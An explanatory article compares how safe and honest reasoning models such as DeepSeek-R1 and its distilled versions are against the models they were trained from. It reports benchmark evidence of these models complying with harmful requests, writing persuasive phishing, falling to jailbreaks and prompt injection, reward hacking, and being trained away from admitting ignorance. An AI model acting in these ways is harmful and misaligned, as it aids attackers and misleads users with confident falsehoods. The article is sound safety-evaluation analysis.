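# Safety and honesty of reasoning models compared with the models they were trained from

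## How reasoning models are made and what they are compared with

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before it gives its final answer. The best-known open example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Reasoning training brings large gains in mathematics, programming and science, but it may also make models less safe or less honest. Since 2025 many researchers have reported that reasoning models refuse harmful requests less often, invent facts more often or deceive more than comparable models without the training. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* that people commonly expected a model able to deliberate before answering to be safer.

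A model that refuses less often than another may have lost some of its tendency to refuse, or it may never have learned to refuse. Comparing the two models can't show which happened unless we know what each was trained from.

### From text predictor to reasoning model

Developers begin by training a base model, which only predicts the next piece of text. When given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions like it. Developers then turn the base model into an instruct model, which follows instructions and usually refuses harmful requests. They first use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers. They then use preference tuning, which trains it using judgments about which of two answers is better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on these comparisons. The older method, reinforcement learning from human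 feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate reward model to predict the judgments, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Reasoning training changes where the reward comes from. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open recipe for training after the base stage, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The method keeps the objective of RLHF but puts a checking program in place of the reward model. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$, training maximizes the average of

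$$v(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\right]$$

Here $v$ is the program's score. The second term is a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities of the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, have moved from those of a reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. Typical checks, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), are unit tests for code and an exact match with the known answer in mathematics.

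DeepSeek's algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It has the model answer the same question several times and scores each answer against the others. With rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$ for a group of $G$ answers, the "advantage" of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model answers an arithmetic problem four times, and the program gives a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else. If only the first answer is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58, so the update makes the correct answer more likely and the other three less likely. If all four were right or all four were wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from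 the problem.

If one of the three losing answers is "I am not sure", it gets −0.58, the same score as a confident wrong number.

The full objective wraps two brakes around the advantage:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio far from 1 in a single update, and the KL term discourages drift over many updates.

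Reasoning models can also be made more cheaply by distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning on the written reasoning of a stronger model. The student model is trained to imitate that reasoning and is not rewarded for its own outputs.

A reasoning model's parent model is the exact checkpoint from which its training started. A sibling model is another model that developers trained separately, starting from the same base model. Parent models vary considerably. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025), a study of RLVR and safety, lists the starting points of several open reasoning models built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The 7B model from the SimpleRL-Zoo project started from a plain base model. CodeR1 started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and two models made by supervised fine-tuning, OpenThinker and s1.1-32B, started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

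### Where refusal is learned

Whether a parent was a base or an instruct model matters because base models seldom refuse. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) states that base models do not refuse harmful requests. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Apertus-8B, an open Swiss model. On OR-Bench, a set of mostly harmless prompts that look harmful, the base model refused 2.1% of prompts and the instruct model 82.6%. On PolyTox, a multilingual test of toxic output where lower is better, the base model scored 45.9 and the instruct model 4.7. Fine-tuning the base model for one epoch on refusals, harmless answers and general instructions raised its OR-Bench refusals to 15.0% and lowered its PolyTox score to 14.4. OR-Bench mainly counts unwanted refusals, so it measures how readily a model refuses but is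 a poor measure of how well it chooses what to refuse.

The best evidence covering every stage of training comes from OLMo 3, a model family whose developers published intermediate checkpoints. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a Think branch and an Instruct branch, each trained with supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, and separate "RL-Zero" runs that apply reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Latif and colleagues tested twelve of the 7B checkpoints on 436 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench. They report unsafe rates (the share of answers that a judge marks as harmful) from two judges.

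| OLMo 3 7B checkpoint | Unsafe rate, Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | Unsafe rate, SORRY-Bench's own judge |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 55.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3% | 24.9% |
| Instruct, after RL | 3.9% | 24.1% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 34.9% |
| Think, after DPO | 12.2% | 46.3% |
| Think, after RL | 7.6% | 34.6% |
| RL from base: maths | 35.1% | 44.1% |
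| RL from base: code | 25.7% | 47.3% |
| RL from base: instruction following | 10.3% | 18.1% |
| RL from base: general | 55.7% | 89.0% |
| RL from base: mix | 20.2% | 37.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) accounts for the large drop in the unsafe rate in both branches. DPO then raises the rate, and reinforcement learning lowers it again. The Think branch is already less safe than the Instruct branch after SFT, so in this family the gap appears before reinforcement learning. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of learning to reason, because the two branches differ in their data as well as their purpose.

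Latif and colleagues ran the base model on a raw text-completion template, without the chat format that the later checkpoints use, and harmless rambling counts as safe. The base model's unsafe rate of 39.0% therefore does not mean that it refused the other 61.0%. Similarly, the RL-Zero run on instruction following had an unsafe rate of 10.3%, which could reflect refusals or useless answers.

The claim that models learn to refuse in instruction tuning also needs some qualifying, because *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work in which base models refused some harmful instructions. They may have learned this from the web. DeepSeek found many answers written by OpenAI's models in the pages it used for pretraining, and some such answers are presumably refusals. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the activation pattern that controls refusal in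 chat models also responded to harmful prompts in the corresponding base models, which suggests that safety tuning connects an existing representation to refusal.

The data used late in pretraining can also affect a model's refusals, though the effect may not appear until later in training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares six branches of a model that differ in their last stretch of pretraining data. The branches refused at about the same rate after SFT, but their rates diverged under an identical DPO recipe. The branch with safety data in its pretraining then refused harmful requests most consistently.

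A model with "instruct" in its name may still comply with most harmful requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of how safety tuning produces refusals, found that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with roughly 70% of the requests on a harmful benchmark. A reasoning model trained from it would have little refusal behavior to lose.

### How DeepSeek made R1-Zero and R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek's training pipeline in unusual detail. DeepSeek trained two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1, from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. The two models were trained in quite different ways.

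R1-Zero is the purer test of reinforcement learning because DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied GRPO directly to V3-Base, using questions in mathematics, coding and logic. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to format, which required the model to put its reasoning between designated tags. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it had seen models exploit them in long training runs. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 sampled answers per question. The pass rate on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

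No part of that reward concerned safety, and the KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from a reference model, was weak. DeepSeek set the penalty's coefficient $\beta$ to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model being trained every 400 steps. After the first 400 steps, the penalty therefore no longer measured distance from V3-Base. It could slow R1-Zero's drift but could not keep it close to V3-Base, so it did little to preserve whatever habits V3-Base had.

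R1 took four stages:

1. Cold start. DeepSeek sampled reasoning from R1-Zero, kept the traces that were readable and ended in a correct answer, and had annotators and DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them in a more conversational style. It then fine-tuned V3-Base on the resulting few thousand examples.
2. First reinforcement learning stage. This used the same kind of rule-based reward as R1-Zero, plus a reward for keeping the trace in one language.
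3. Second supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek sampled answers from the stage 2 model and kept only correct ones, which gave about 600,000 reasoning examples. It added about 200,000 others, such as writing, factual questions and translation, partly by reusing the SFT data of DeepSeek-V3. It then fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set, so stage 3 started over from the base model and not from the stage 2 checkpoint.
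4. Second reinforcement learning stage. This ran for 1,700 steps. Rule-based rewards for reasoning continued throughout, and in the last 400 steps DeepSeek added general prompts, scored by one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety.

DeepSeek trained the safety reward model on 106,000 prompts whose responses were labeled "safe" or "unsafe". The reward model scored both the reasoning trace and the final answer. The training questions for this stage included 12,000 on harmlessness. DeepSeek kept the stage short because it found that longer training against preference-based rewards can lead to reward hacking, where the score rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not.

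Because training restarted in stage 3, R1's weights never went through R1-Zero's 10,400 steps or the first reinforcement learning stage. Those runs influenced R1 only through the text they produced. R1 itself was trained by supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, followed by 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning, fewer than a quarter of which included a safety reward. Attributing R1's behavior to "pure reinforcement learning" therefore confuses it with R1-Zero.

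DeepSeek-V3, the instruct model that people most often compare with R1, was trained from the same base model through its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. R1 was therefore not trained from V3, although V3 supplied data and helped to write R1's training examples. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 was somewhat less safe than V3 when neither had an external filter, but R1 cannot have lost V3's refusals, because it never had V3's weights. The difference between the two models combines the effects of reasoning training, different fine-tuning data and a different amount of safety reward.

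### The parents of the distilled models

DeepSeek also released six smaller models, made by supervised fine-tuning of other companies' open models on the 800,000 examples from stage 3. It did no reinforcement learning afterwards. Researchers use these models heavily because they are cheap to run, so it matters which model each one was made from.

| Distilled model | Parent | Kind of parent |
|---|---|---|
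| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Base, specialized in mathematics |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Base, specialized in mathematics |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | Base |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Base |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Base |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Instruct, safety-trained |

Of the six distilled models, only R1-Distill-Llama-70B had a safety-trained parent, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. That parent does refuse harmful requests. Neuwinger and colleagues found that it gave unsafe answers to 13.0% of the English requests they took from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts. For the other five, the instruct model of the same size and family is a sibling, not the parent. *DeepSeek-R1* can cause confusion here because it compares the distilled models with "their original instruction-tuned counterparts".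 If R1-Distill-Llama-8B refuses less than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the natural reading is that the instruct model received safety training and the distilled model received very little. Only for R1-Distill-Llama-70B would a drop in refusals from the parent be a real loss, and that model's training used no reward.

### Three outcomes and three explanations

Reports that reasoning models are "less safe" or "less honest" refer to at least three different outcomes. The first is refusal of harmful requests, usually measured by the unsafe rate. The second is factual accuracy. A model fails here when it hallucinates, meaning that it states something false or unsupported as fact. Researchers would often prefer that it abstain, either by saying "I don't know" or by declining a question that has no answer. The third is deception, where a model asserts something it has the information to recognize as false,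 or conceals what actually led to its answer. A model can hallucinate without deceiving, and it can give accurate information when it helps with a harmful request.

Training can move these outcomes in different directions. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, V3-Base answered 20.1% correctly. R1-Zero answered 30.3% correctly after training on checkable problems, with rewards only for correctness and format. These scores don't show how many of the remaining questions R1-Zero declined to answer and how many it answered with made-up information.

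When a reasoning model has less of some trait than the model it was trained from, one possible explanation is selection, meaning that the reward favored answers that lacked the trait. In the arithmetic example, "I am not sure" always earns 0 while a guess sometimes earns 1, so training discourages admitting ignorance. If selection is responsible, the loss should grow with the amount of reward training, appear even in models whose parents had the trait firmly, and shrink when experimenters change which answers are rewarded. The argument is less direct for harmful requests. R1-Zero's training questions covered mathematics, code and logic, so its reward had no chance to penalize refusals of harmful requests. Selection would have to work through something more general, such as a habit of always producing an answer.

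The neglected safety data explanation holds that training left out or diluted the examples that teach the trait, so the trait faded or the model never acquired it. The reward need not be harmful. If so, adding safety data during or after reasoning training should prevent or repair most of the loss, and supervised fine-tuning on harmless reasoning text, which involves no reward, should cause a similar loss. A reasoning model trained from a base model should show less of the trait than the instruct model made from the same base, but no less than the base model itself. A loss that grows with the number of training steps is consistent with both selection and neglect, because forgetting also builds up over time. To separate them, an experimenter has to vary the reward while holding the data and the length of training fixed.

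The last possibility is that the difference is a measurement artifact, caused by the choice of comparison model, judge, prompt or score rather than by a change in the trait. An artifact should shrink, vanish or reverse when researchers switch judges, reword the prompts, score only the final answer, or compare the reasoning model with its true parent instead of a sibling. The OLMo 3 result passes one of these checks. After reinforcement learning, the Think model had a higher unsafe rate than the Instruct model with both judges tested, though the gap was 3.7 points with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10.5 points with SORRY-Bench's own judge.

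## Refusal of harmful requests in released models

DeepSeek published the most detailed comparison of R1 with V3, in a safety report that accompanies *DeepSeek-R1*. Its online service applies a filter to both models, which checks messages against a list of keywords and sends suspicious conversations to V3 to decide whether to retract the answer. The DeepSeek scores below exclude this filter unless the text says otherwise, because people who download the models run them without it and it doesn't reflect how training changed them.

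### DeepSeek's in-house questions

DeepSeek wrote 20 Chinese questions for each of 28 kinds of risk and translated them all into English, for a total of 1,120 questions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labeled each answer as unsafe if it broke DeepSeek's standards, safe if it dealt with the question while warning about the risk, or a rejection if it only declined. People also labeled a sample of the answers, and their labels matched GPT-4o's more than 95% of the time.

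| Category | V3 unsafe | R1 unsafe | V3 rejected | R1 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 20.3% | 19.7% | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Illegal activity | 17.3% | 28.9% | 13.9% | 8.6% |
| Harmful behavior | 17.5% | 32.5% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Ethics | 13.1% | 16.9% | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| All questions | 17.6% | 25.2% | 8.1% | 5.6% |

R1 is no worse than V3 on discrimination, but its unsafe rate is nearly double V3's on harmful behavior, a category that covers physical and psychological harm, privacy and economic interests. Calculated from the percentages, the totals are 282 unsafe answers for R1 and 197 for V3. Illegal activity accounts for 51 of the 85 extra unsafe answers and harmful behavior for 30.

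R1's unsafe rate was 7.6 percentage points higher than V3's. Only about a third of that gap, 2.5 points, comes from R1 rejecting fewer questions. The other 5.1 points come from a drop in safe answers, from 74.3% for V3 to 69.2% for R1.

Is 7.6 points more than sampling error? If all the questions were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.176\times0.824}{1120}+\frac{0.252\times0.748}{1120}}\approx 0.017$$

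or 1.7 points, so the gap would be 4.4 standard errors wide. But half the questions are translations of the other half, and a model that answers a question unsafely in Chinese will often do the same in English. In the worst case the translations add no information and there are really only 560 questions. The standard error then rises to 2.4 points and the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 3 to 12 points, which still excludes zero. The formula also ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions, which usually makes a comparison more precise. Errors by the judge are a separate worry. GPT-4o and the human labelers disagreed on up to 5% of answers, and if those errors fell mainly on one model they could account for a good part of the gap.

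DeepSeek also tested the models in 50 languages, translating all the questions into common languages and some of them into rarer ones, for a total of 9,330 questions. It gave 5 points for a safe answer, 4 for a rejection and 0 for an unsafe answer. V3 scored 75.3% of the possible points and R1 scored 74.2%. The new scoring doesn't explain why the gap is so small, because under it the Chinese and English results above come to about 80.8% for V3 and 73.7% for R1. V3's score is more than five percentage points lower in the 50-language test, while R1's is about the same. V3's safety training may have worked best in Chinese and English, which dominate its data, and its advantage over R1 may not carry over well to other languages.

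### Whether the judge reads the trace

DeepSeek also reports scores on six public benchmarks, including HarmBench. Higher scores indicate safer responses. The table lists R1 twice, once with the reasoning trace hidden from the judge and once with the trace included.

| Model and text judged | HarmBench | Mean of the other five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| V3, answer | 67.0 | 96.4 |
| R1, answer only | 58.0 | 96.0 |
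| R1, trace and answer | 35.0 | 96.1 |

R1 scores 9 points lower than V3 on HarmBench when the judge reads only the answers, and 32 points lower when the judge also reads R1's trace, which V3 doesn't have. The 9-point gap is a fairer measure of whether R1 still refuses. For someone who runs R1 and can read everything it writes, the score that includes the trace is the relevant one, because harmful instructions in a trace are as usable as those in an answer.

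On the other five benchmarks, the two models score almost the same. This is weak evidence that they are equally safe, because nearly every score is above 94, which leaves little room for a difference. One of the five, BBQ, tests for social bias rather than refusal.

DeepSeek attributes R1's poor HarmBench result to copyright. For example, R1 doesn't refuse requests for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", which HarmBench counts as unsafe. DeepSeek gives no scores by category to support this. In an outside test, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) used 200 HarmBench requests from six categories, none of them copyright. Llama-Guard, a model built to classify unsafe text, marked 30.0% of R1's responses as harmful and 18.0% of V3's. The 95% interval for that 12-point gap is about 4 to 20 points, so copyright can't be the whole explanation.

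| HarmBench category | V3 harmful | R1 harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, drugs | 3.6% | 46.4% |
| Cybercrime | 35.0% | 42.5% |
| Misinformation | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Illegal activity | 3.4% | 12.1% |
| General harm | 4.8% | 9.5% |
| Harassment | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Requests about chemical and biological weapons or drugs account for half of the gap, or 12 of R1's 24 additional harmful responses. The percentages imply that there were 28 such requests, of which R1 answered 13 harmfully and V3 one. Without this category, the gap shrinks to 7 points on 172 requests, which could be due to chance. V3 evidently learned to refuse requests about dangerous substances much better than R1 did, but it complied with half of the misinformation requests, which left little room for R1 to do worse there. Marjanović and colleagues set out to assess both responses and reasoning chains, so R1's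 reasoning chains may also contribute to the gap.

### Where R1 comes out safer than V3

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, compared the same two models on a much larger set of requests and got a more mixed result. One of the four tests, AirBench, has 5,694 prompts based on government regulations and company policies. The other three concern cybersecurity: requests for help with cyberattacks, misuse of a tool that runs code, and conversations in which the model is told to trick someone with personalized phishing messages. GPT-4o judged the final answers.

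| Share of safe responses | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AirBench (5,694 prompts) | 38.8% | 51.6% |
| Cyberattack requests (377) | 14.6% | 7.4% |
| Code interpreter misuse (500) | 82.2% | 49.6% |
| Phishing conversations (200) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

R1 is almost 13 points safer on AirBench, far more than sampling error would explain, but almost 33 points less safe on code interpreter misuse. A general loss of refusal should also have shown up on AirBench, the broadest test, so these results suggest that the two models' safety training covered risks unevenly.

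The scoring may also exaggerate the gap on technical tasks. For AirBench and the first two cybersecurity tests, Zhou and colleagues counted a response as safe if it contained nothing that would help with the harmful request. A model that attempts the task and fails can therefore count as safe. R1 is better at programming, so it could score worse than V3 on these tasks even if both attempted them equally often.

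On 250 harmless prompts from the XSTest benchmark that look dangerous, R1 fully answered 96.0% and V3 fully answered 98.0%. The difference is only five prompts, but the results don't suggest that R1 is simply more compliant than V3.

Zhou and colleagues also scored the traces separately. On AirBench, 48.5% of R1's traces were safe, against 51.6% of its answers, and on code interpreter misuse, 38.9% of traces were safe, against 49.6% of answers. Both gaps are smaller than the 23 points that DeepSeek found on HarmBench. Sometimes R1 listed ways to do what the user wanted before noticing the problem and refusing. In other cases it noticed the problem early and steered toward a legitimate version of the task, but mentioned some related information on the way. Including the traces doesn't change either comparison with V3, because R1's traces were safer than V3's answers on AirBench, and R1's answers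 were already less safe than V3's on code interpreter misuse.

### How much help an unsafe answer gives

An unsafe rate counts a vague answer the same as a working plan. To compare how helpful the unsafe answers were, Zhou and colleagues took the AirBench prompts that both models in a pair had answered unsafely and scored the answers with two reward models. R1 scored higher than V3, and R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored higher than Llama 3.3. Because each comparison uses only these shared prompts, differences in how often the models refuse don't explain the result.

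Every open model attempted phishing in at least 96% of the phishing conversations, so the main comparison is the quality of the attempts. Llama 3.3 graded the messages from 0 to 5 for persuasion, rapport and argument. V3 averaged 2.17 and R1 averaged 2.89, with the largest difference in persuasion (2.58 for V3 and 3.78 for R1). The distilled model averaged 1.96 and its parent 1.61.

This reflects greater ability more than a weaker tendency to refuse. A model that reasons better will presumably write a better phishing message if it writes one at all. The AirBench scores also need some caution, because the reasoning models wrote more detailed and structured answers, and reward models can favor longer answers even when they are no better. DeepSeek tried to limit this bias in its own helpfulness reward model by matching the lengths of good and bad examples in training.

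### Tests in Chinese

DeepSeek's models have many Chinese users, and Chinese regulators have their own list of content that chatbots must not produce. Two groups built tests from that list and reached different conclusions.

Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025) wrote 3,100 test cases in Chinese and English for *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*. They used GPT-4o and a Qwen model to judge the responses, and people checked a sample.

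| Unsafe responses | V3, English | R1, English | V3, Chinese | R1, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 9.9% | 59.5% | 4.5% | 14.8% |
| Discrimination | 21.1% | 54.3% | 14.1% | 27.3% |
| Commercial misconduct | 11.2% | 69.0% | 12.4% | 28.0% |
| Infringement of rights | 9.4% | 66.1% | 6.1% | 19.7% |

The first row includes terrorism, violence and false information as well as political content. R1 is worse in every cell, by about 13 points on average in Chinese and 49 in English. These figures are hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's own, which show a gap of 7.6 points across both languages and none on discrimination.

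Ying and colleagues blame R1's visible chain of thought, but they did not test this, since they never compared R1 with its reasoning shown and hidden. DeepSeek's HarmBench scores show that visible traces can greatly increase an unsafe rate, and Marjanović and colleagues noticed that R1 often wrote no trace when asked in Chinese about cultural values. If the judges read the traces, these two facts could explain part of the difference between the languages.

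Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), of the telecommunications company China Unicom, tested R1 and V3 only in Chinese in *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*. In the benchmark's multiple-choice part, which tests whether models can identify risky content, R1 was right 71.4% of the time and V3 84.2%. In the other part, where the models were asked risky questions directly, R1 refused 67.6% and V3 59.8%. These percentages imply that there were 463 questions and that R1 refused 36 more than V3, which is somewhat more than chance would explain. Both models almost never gave harmful answers (0.0% for R1 and 0.4% for V3).

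The multiple-choice result may partly reflect the test's format. In one published example, about a disputed reef in the South China Sea, R1 restated the Chinese government's position and never chose an option. The team calls that response safe, but it doesn't contain the letter a correct answer requires. The score also measures whether a model can recognize risky content, which is a different skill from declining to produce it. R1 did better on the study's direct measure of refusals in Chinese.

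### Distilled models and their parents

None of the comparisons so far can show that reasoning training removed refusal behavior, because V3 and R1 were trained separately from the same base model. R1-Distill-Llama-70B is more useful here because it was trained from a model that already had safety training.

Zhou and colleagues found that the distilled model was less safe than its parent on all four tests. The share of safe responses fell from 52.9% to 46.0% on AirBench, from 27.1% to 22.3% on cyberattack requests, from 70.4% to 43.2% on code interpreter misuse and from 4.0% to zero in the phishing conversations. Only the drop on cyberattack requests is within sampling error. Zhou and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning weakened the effect of the model's earlier safety training, as previous research had found for fine-tuning in general. Since DeepSeek used no reward to train this model, selection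 could have affected it only through habits it learned by imitating models in R1's line. Among the released models, these drops are the clearest evidence for neglected safety data as an explanation.

The pattern doesn't hold in Chinese. A follow-up paper, *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), tests all six distilled models on the same benchmark, along with the instruct model of the same size and family as each. Only the instruct model in the last row of the table is one that DeepSeek distilled into, although the paper describes all of them that way. Each cell gives the instruct model's result first and the distilled model's second.

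| Distilled model | Risk identified correctly | Refusals | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 51.5%, 54.4% | 59.0%, 59.0% | 15.8%, 7.1% |
| Qwen-7B | 70.0%, 66.5% | 64.1%, 60.5% | 7.1%, 3.0% |
| Llama-8B | 69.2%, 76.5% | 60.7%, 59.4% | 3.7%, 3.0% |
| Qwen-14B | 91.6%, 81.9% | 63.9%, 59.4% | 0.0%, 1.3% |
| Qwen-32B | 87.7%, 82.1% | 63.7%, 62.9% | 0.0%, 0.9% |
| Llama-70B | 87.4%, 82.6% | 52.5%, 55.1% | 6.9%, 3.5% |

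The distilled models were worse at identifying risk in four of the six pairs, and the team concludes that distillation harms safety. However, in the one pair with a true parent, refusals rose slightly and harmful answers fell by half. The team suggests that, for the 8B model, Llama had seen little Chinese and learned from the Chinese examples in DeepSeek's fine-tuning data. The same may be true of the 70B model. If so, the same fine-tuning data reduced safety behavior in English, where the parent had plenty of it, and added some in Chinese, where the parent had less.

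### R1 against o3-mini

Several early reports compared R1 with o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025), in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, sent 1,260 unsafe prompts to o3-mini and to the distilled 70B model, which they called "DeepSeek-R1". They used the distilled model because the full R1 was too large for their computer. They confirmed 151 unsafe responses from the distilled model (12.0%) and 15 from o3-mini (1.2%).

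The tenfold difference is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning training, because both models had it. They also differ in company, underlying model and amount of safety training, and any of these could contribute to the difference. In addition, only o3-mini was tested with a filter. OpenAI's interface blocked 565 of the prompts, apparently before they reached the model, and the team counted each block as a safe response. They acknowledge that they were assessing OpenAI's whole system, and their data don't show how o3-mini would have answered the blocked prompts.

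Zhou and colleagues also found o3-mini much safer than either R1 model. Its rate of safe responses on AirBench was 70.1%, which was also higher than that of V3 or Llama 3.3. A commercial reasoning model can therefore refuse more harmful requests than some instruct models do, but it isn't known how much of that comes from the model itself and how much from any safeguards around it.

### Qwen pairs and later releases

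If reasoning training itself reduced refusal, other model families should also refuse less after it. The evidence from Alibaba's QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from early 2025, is weak because researchers didn't compare it with the model it was trained from. Ying and colleagues found an average unsafe rate of 26.6% for QwQ-32B and 3.6% for Qwen-Max, but Qwen-Max is a separate flagship model, and there is no evidence that reasoning training caused the gap. *Weakest Link in the Chain*, discussed below, compared QwQ-32B with a Qwen model for programming.

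Alibaba released better pairs for comparison later in 2025, when it published instruct and thinking versions of the same models together. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) tests two of these pairs, along with the updated versions of V3 and R1. It uses 120 new prompts in the same six HarmBench categories that Marjanović and colleagues used.

| Pair | Instruct model, unsafe | Reasoning model, unsafe |
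|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3-0324 and R1-0528 | 30.8% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct-2507 and Thinking-2507 | 10.0% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B Instruct and Thinking | 10.0% | 5.8% |

The reasoning model is never less safe than the other model in its pair. But with only 120 prompts, the margin of error for the DeepSeek pair is roughly 12 points either way, so this comparison could easily miss a gap like the 7.6 points in DeepSeek's own test. The newer V3, V3-0324, showed no special caution on chemical and biological weapons and drugs, the topics that produced half of the gap between the original models. It gave unsafe responses to 9 of the 20 prompts on these topics, and R1-0528 did so for 8.

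The same test also covered models whose reasoning users can switch on or off, and some of these got worse with reasoning on. The original Qwen3-235B went from 12.5% to 30.0% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 18.3% to 32.5%, while Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 improved slightly. The problem seems to have disappeared from the Qwen family within one round of releases, which suggests that reasoning training does not inevitably weaken refusal.

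### Adversarial prompts

A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get around a model's refusals. DeepSeek randomly combined its in-house questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates, and V3 gave unsafe responses 36.4% of the time and R1 85.9%. With the external filter on, the rates were 2.3% for V3 and 4.3% for R1.

Outside tests don't reproduce that gap. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) reports that, on average across 35 kinds of attack, attacks succeeded less often against R1 than against its non-reasoning counterpart. They succeeded about equally often against QwQ-32B (39.1%) and the Qwen programming model (38.8%).

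| Test | Non-reasoning DeepSeek model | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 36.4% | 85.9% |
| Marjanović and colleagues | 66.0% | 72.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 84.6% | 73.9% |
| *Weakest Link in the Chain* | 39.1% | 34.9% |
| *FlagEval Findings Report* (later versions) | 66.7% | 39.6% |

The 6.5-point gap that Marjanović and colleagues found is within sampling error, and R1 did better in the three tests below it. R1 also did better against the attacks used by Ying and colleagues, which succeeded against V3 95% to 100% of the time in many categories and against R1 typically 80% to 95% of the time. They found the reverse with direct requests. Zhou and colleagues saw cases where R1 recognized a disguised request in its trace and then gave a fairly safe answer, which an instruct model has less opportunity to do. But the reasoning models tended to do worse in their tests of prompt injection,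 where text in the input is meant to override the model's instructions. Those attacks succeeded 40.2% of the time against R1 and 34.3% against V3, a difference that chance could explain, but 39.0% against the distilled 70B model and only 25.1% against its parent.

DeepSeek's figure for R1 is somewhat higher than the 72.5% and 73.9% that two other teams found, but its figure for V3 is only about half of theirs. DeepSeek wrote the templates and chose V3's safety data, so V3 may have been trained on similar attacks, though DeepSeek doesn't report whether it was. R1's figure may also be higher because it covers the trace as well as the answer. DeepSeek's in-house results list R1 only once, under the name its benchmark table uses for the two together, and a trace that works through a disguised request could count as unsafe even when the answer is safe.

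## Factual errors and admitting ignorance in released models

When a model gets a factual question, it can answer correctly, answer wrongly or abstain. If it gives $C$ correct answers, $W$ wrong answers and $A$ abstentions on $N$ questions, then

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{C}{N},\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{W}{N},\qquad \text{abstention rate}=\frac{A}{N}$$

and the three rates add up to 1. Accuracy and hallucination can therefore rise together if abstention falls. Suppose a developer gives a model the same 100 questions before and after reasoning training:

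| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| After training | 50 | 40 | 10 |

The trained model attempts 30 more questions and gives 10 more correct answers and 20 more wrong ones. Its accuracy rises from 40% to 50%, but its hallucination rate doubles. When it does answer, it is correct 56% of the time, down from 67%. Reporting only accuracy would make this look like an improvement.

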